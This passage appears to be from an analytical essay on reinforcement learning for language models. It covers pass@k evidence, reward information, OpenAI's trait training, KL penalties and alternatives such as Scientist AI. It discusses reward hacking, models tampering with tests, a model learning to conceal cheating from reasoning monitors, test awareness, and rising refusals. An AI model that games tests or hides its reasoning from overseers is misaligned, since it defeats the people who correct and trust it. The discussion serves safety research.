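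For this to work, a rich environment has to make many abilities useful for earning a simple reward. That is plausible, since all these abilities helped animals reproduce. A learning algorithm also has to find them in a practical amount of time, which the paper conjectures is possible. Even if both conditions hold, the conclusion is only about what abilities a system would have, not how it would use them. A robot rewarded for cleanliness might be able to teach children tidy habits, but it could also lock them out of the kitchen, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer teaching.

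In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) proposed a research programme based on this idea. They think developers have nearly used up the human data that can improve a strong model, and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. They want agents to learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurements such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. In mathematics, they cite Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then used RL with a proof-checking program to generate about 100 million more.

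Silver and Sutton also respond to the worry about badly chosen rewards, arguing that user feedback could adjust which measurements count, so people could correct a bad reward before it did much damage. They concede that an agent acting alone for long periods leaves people fewer chances to intervene. The correction also relies on users noticing the problem, and an agent that depends on their approval has an incentive to hide it.

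Mathematics and coding suit this programme because a checker can test an answer within seconds. In other fields, testing a theory can take centuries. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the earth and the other planets orbit the sun, which implied that the stars should appear to shift as the earth moves. Astronomers first measured that shift in 1838. When Copernicus revived the idea in 1543, his model predicted the planets' positions no better than Ptolemy's, so a grader that scored theories on accuracy would have given it no advantage.

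### Whether RL adds abilities or only sharpens them

Even in mathematics, researchers disagree about what RL teaches. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose steeply, which may be because the model learned new mathematics or because it just became more likely to give answers it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

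Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its averages over the two problems are:

| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 45% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the ordinary score and halved the number of problems the model can solve at all.

Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems than base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers also checked that the base models weren't just guessing. Among the hardest school-level problems that the base model solved, it had produced at least one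 sound line of reasoning for 24 out of 25. The base model also assigned high probability to the answers that the RL-trained model wrote, so RL had apparently increased the frequency of answers that the base model could already produce.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar crossover in a newer model with 14 billion parameters. Success on the first attempt rose by 2.1 percentage points, while success within 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The last two figures would fit 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, in which case the drop comes from a single problem.

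A first-attempt score also depends on how much a model is allowed to write. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from and split each gain into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. Under tight limits, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. With enough room to write, most of the gain came from being right more often. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four test sets. The RL model solved 144 physics problems that the starting model did not, but only 3.5% of those successes held up when Yang resampled or read them.

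Yang's starting models had already learned to reason at length, however, and several had learned this by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL. Abilities that R1 gained through RL would therefore count as the starting model's. Yue and colleagues' argument has a similar gap. They found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, widens the range of problems it can solve, but the stronger model may owe its ability to RL or simply to being larger.

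The best evidence for new abilities comes from tasks that pre-training can't have covered. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used puzzles based on an old Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. They invented a programming notation for the puzzles, so no model could have seen a solution. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. These 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

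GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because every attempt scored 0. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and switched back to pass-or-fail once the model occasionally succeeded. For about 450 more steps, the model still passed less than 1% of the time, but then its success rate rose abruptly and it eventually solved the whole test set. In related experiments, models could handle harder versions of a task and some new combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of strategy.

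Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches models to combine skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues claim in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills in RL by composing old ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's skill from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if earlier training had included some worked two-part examples.

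Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain much of this disagreement. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what pre-training had covered. RL improved first attempts at such problems but didn't improve success within 128 attempts. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally and which they call its "edge of competence", did raise success within 128 attempts, even on problems with 15 to 20 operations. RL also helped models in an unfamiliar setting only if they had seen a little of it in pre-training. It was enough for 1% of the pre-training examples to come from that setting, but 0.1% was too little.

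On this account, Yue and colleagues saw no new abilities because standard mathematics and coding tests resemble material the base models had already been trained on. RL can add abilities, but it seems to build them from pieces the model already has, and it needs either occasional successes or partial credit to get started. When a model has neither, developers may be able to help it start. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL on a planned sequence of training problems, called a curriculum, can give a model reasoning ability that its base model lacked. Yang is less optimistic, because two published methods that give hints during training added at most 1.8 percentage points of newly solved problems.

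So the defenders are right that RL can go beyond imitation, although it does so less often than rising scores suggest. For safety, it matters less whether RL adds a new ability or makes an existing one more frequent. A coding model that tampers with its tests once in a thousand attempts can already cheat, but a company would still much rather have that model than one that cheats every time after RL.

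### One score for a long attempt

Another complaint is that RL learns very little from each attempt. If an attempt passes with probability p, the result carries this much information on average, in bits:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail score gives an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 50%, 0.08 bits when it is 1%, and about 0.01 bits when it is one in a thousand. An attempt may run to 10,000 tokens, and pre-training on a text of that length would give the model a separate correction for each token. The title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's paper refers to this inefficiency, and Turing's child guessing a poem had the same problem. It gets worse as tasks get longer, because an agent that works for a day may still get only one score.

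A defender can reply that RL doesn't need much information if the model already knows most of what it has to do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that RL mainly affects a few tokens at which an answer could go in several directions. Replacing the base model's choices at those points with the RL model's recovers most of the gain in accuracy. Yang also cites a study in which training on a single problem produced most of the improvement that a full dataset did. Choosing between existing habits takes few bits, but learning the factory puzzles took more, and the partial credit supplied them. For example, if a program is rewarded for the share of ten tests it passes, it can get eleven possible scores, which carry up to about 3.5 bits.

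The reply defends RL's efficiency, but it doesn't help the developer control what the model learns, because a one-bit reward can indicate that the tests passed but not whether the model passed them honestly.

### Rewarding good conduct

If RL strengthens whatever the developer rewards, the developer could reward honesty. In June 2026 Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published a large test of this idea, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then had a language model write difficult conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. In one, a student who has lost the data for a laboratory report asks for something honest to hand in within 45 minutes. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good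 response.

The researchers replaced 5% of a normal RL mixture with these conversations. They compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and computing power but trained only on the normal mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered deception, reward hacking, health advice and more, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on 3.

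A control experiment suggests that the reward itself was responsible. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten evaluations they checked. In another version, all the trait conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, a large improvement, although it still cheated often. Good conduct spread from health conversations to coding tasks, much as bad conduct had spread from coding tests to sabotage in Anthropic's experiment.

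Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the training. They told the models to play a harmful medical adviser, which cut the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144 and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. They also retrained models to give bad medical advice:

| Evaluation | Fall without RL | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
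| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily as the comparison model, but the damage spread much less. The comparison model had not been through any RL, so the resistance might come from a large amount of RL of any kind, as the researchers acknowledge.

The trait-trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Refusal doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models answered.

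Test awareness is harder to rule out. The researchers point out that the model improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, but the average gain on these was only 3.6 percentage points, well under half the overall figure. Those evaluations may have been harder to improve on, or part of the gain on others may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

OpenAI ran the training, built many of the evaluations and chose which ones to include, so it may have picked favourable tests. Outside researchers could address this by repeating the work on other models, but their results still wouldn't show why a model behaves well. A model that aims to help users would improve on these evaluations, and so would one that aims for high scores and has learned that graders like honesty. The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could help distinguish the two. Researchers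 could train copies of the model to believe that the grader now prefers flattery and users prefer honesty, then see which preference the copies follow.

Training that makes conduct resistant to harmful changes may also make it harder to correct a trait the developer chose badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues included openness to correction among their traits, and they warn against locking in undesirable ones.

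In an August 2026 Anthropic study, automated researchers worked on mitigating ten alignment failures in models. Systems like these could try far more remedies than a human team. But if they keep whichever remedy most improves a safety score, their search becomes another round of selection, and a remedy that hides a failure can score higher than one that removes it. Keeping some tests hidden from the automated researchers would be as important as keeping some hidden from the models themselves.

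### How far RL moves a model

RL's defenders also argue that it makes only the changes a task requires. Developers often encourage this with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the reference policy, π is the policy in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π assigns more probability to outputs that π<sub>0</sub> rarely produces.

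The protection this gives depends on β. Suppose that on an impossible coding task the reference model tampers with the tests once in 1,000 attempts, and only tampering earns a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the best policy under the penalty tampers about 0.7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it tampers about 96% of the time. A stronger penalty would also hold back honest solutions that were rare at the start, since the formula applies to all rare outputs alike. Yue and colleagues found that adding a small penalty left first-attempt success about the same but greatly lowered success within 128 attempts.

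Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL is fairly conservative even without the penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by RL and others by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating supplied answers. Among copies that reached the same skill on the new task, RL left scores on unrelated tasks nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

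The researchers traced the difference to where the training examples came from. RL trains a model on its own outputs, so it mostly shifts probability between outputs the model already produces. The earlier example model gave the correct answers A and B 70% and 10% of the time and a wrong answer 20% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives 87.5% A and 12.5% B, at a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original. Training it to imitate a teacher who always writes B gives a divergence of 2.3, although both resulting models are always right. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions and with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradients lead to the fully successful policy closest to the starting one.

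In their experiments, a model's KL divergence from the original model on the new task predicted how much it forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Learning from wrong answers mattered little, since a method that sampled the model's own answers and imitated the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. In the small experiment, fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to the original caused even less forgetting than RL did. The advantage therefore comes from staying close to the original model, and RL is a convenient way to do that.

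The solution nearest to the starting model can still be a bad one. Suppose that on a hard task the starting model cheats successfully in 5% of attempts and solves the problem honestly in 1%. The closest policy that always gets the reward keeps those proportions, so it cheats 83% of the time. A policy that always solved the problem honestly would be much further from the starting model. RL's conservatism therefore favours cheating when the starting model succeeds more often by cheating than by honest work.

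Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of knowledge and skill. They used moderate-sized models that each learned one new task, and they don't know whether the result holds for the largest models. Good conduct may also be easier to lose than skill. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI before its reasoning training. The documents about bad behaviour made it less aligned in similar situations, but this effect tended to disappear after the reasoning training. The documents about good behaviour made little difference in realistic conversations and agentic tasks. These are early results from one model, but they suggest that a disposition can fade during training that preserves a model's abilities.

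### What critics would use instead

Critics have proposed several ways to replace or change outcome-based RL. These differ in cost and in what developers would have to give up. With any of them, developers would still select among the resulting systems.

| Approach | Ability | Main cost | Remaining risk | Where selection remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and written principles | Strong where good examples exist | Expert examples, or a stronger model to copy | Copied faults, and principles that later training weakens | Choice of examples and of finished models |
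| Rewards for steps | Similar to RL, with better feedback | Checking every step | Steps that look right to the checker | Every update |
| Scientist AI | Explanation and prediction, without action | Research on an unproven design | People turn its predictions into plans | Choice of theories and of finished models |
| Narrow systems | Strong in one field | A separate system for each field | Dangerous skills within the field | Every update and every product choice |

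Imitation avoids the search for exploits, because the model never tries things to see what scores well. However, it is limited by the supply of examples. A small model can learn a lot by copying R1, but R1 had to be made first. Developers who run short of human examples often train a model on the best of its own answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. This is also selection by reward, and in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments it behaved almost exactly like RL.

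Written principles can explain to a model why some conduct is good, which a bare score can't. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces some of its models' misbehaviour as agents largely to pre-training, which later training had failed to correct because nearly all the alignment training used ordinary chat. Anthropic now trains its model Claude with documents based on its constitution (a written statement of the values it wants Claude to have), good answers to difficult questions, and varied training environments. All three reduced misbehaviour in staged situations that Anthropic had kept out of training. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that some of the benefit of teaching reasons survived later RL, which is more encouraging than OpenAI's results with documents.

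Principles and RL may work better together than separately. The Decoder contrasts Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's trait training and notes that nobody has compared them directly. A useful comparison would put a model trained each way through the same long run of task-focused RL, because good conduct seems most likely to fade during that stage.

Rewarding each step addresses the complaint that one score covers a whole attempt. If a model makes a mistake in the fourth of five steps, a checker can penalise that step and reward the three sound ones before it. Zhang and colleagues found that such rewards reduced reward hacking and made the reasoning more accurate. Steps were easy to check in their artificial problems, because every problem came with a complete map of the correct ones. DeepSeek had less success when it developed R1. It found that general reasoning doesn't divide neatly into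 steps, that judging whether a step is correct is difficult, and that a model trained to judge steps is itself open to reward hacking.

Grading every step of a model's written reasoning would also conflict with monitoring, because it would put the same kind of pressure on that reasoning as OpenAI's penalty for suspicious reasoning, which taught a model to conceal its cheating. It would be safer to reward actions, such as running the tests or reporting a broken one, and leave the private reasoning ungraded.

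Yoshua Bengio's proposal departs further from current practice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists. It could also serve as a safeguard on an ordinary AI agent by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

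Training such a system would still involve a score, but the score could favour honesty. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it answers 70%, its average score is −0.61. If it claims to be 99% sure, its average falls to −1.39. Understating its confidence would also lower its average. As long as the outcomes are already fixed, the system also can't improve its score by changing the world. This removes much of the incentive that worries critics of RL, at least for questions with known answers. But for a question such as whether a new kind of agent would seize power, there would be no outcome to score until it was too late to prevent the harm.

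A good predictor can also become part of an agent if someone repeatedly asks it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carries out the answer. Using a predictor to screen an agent's actions for danger would have the same weakness as other safety tests, because an agent trained to pass this screening would learn any harmful actions whose danger the predictor underestimated.

Narrow systems, which Acemoglu prefers, can do less, which also limits the damage they can cause. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins can't persuade a user to give it a password. But a company that wants an agent to handle a whole project would have to connect several narrow systems or buy a general one from a competitor. Narrow training would also lose a benefit found in OpenAI's trait study, where rewarding good conduct in medical conversations reduced cheating on code only because one model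 did both.
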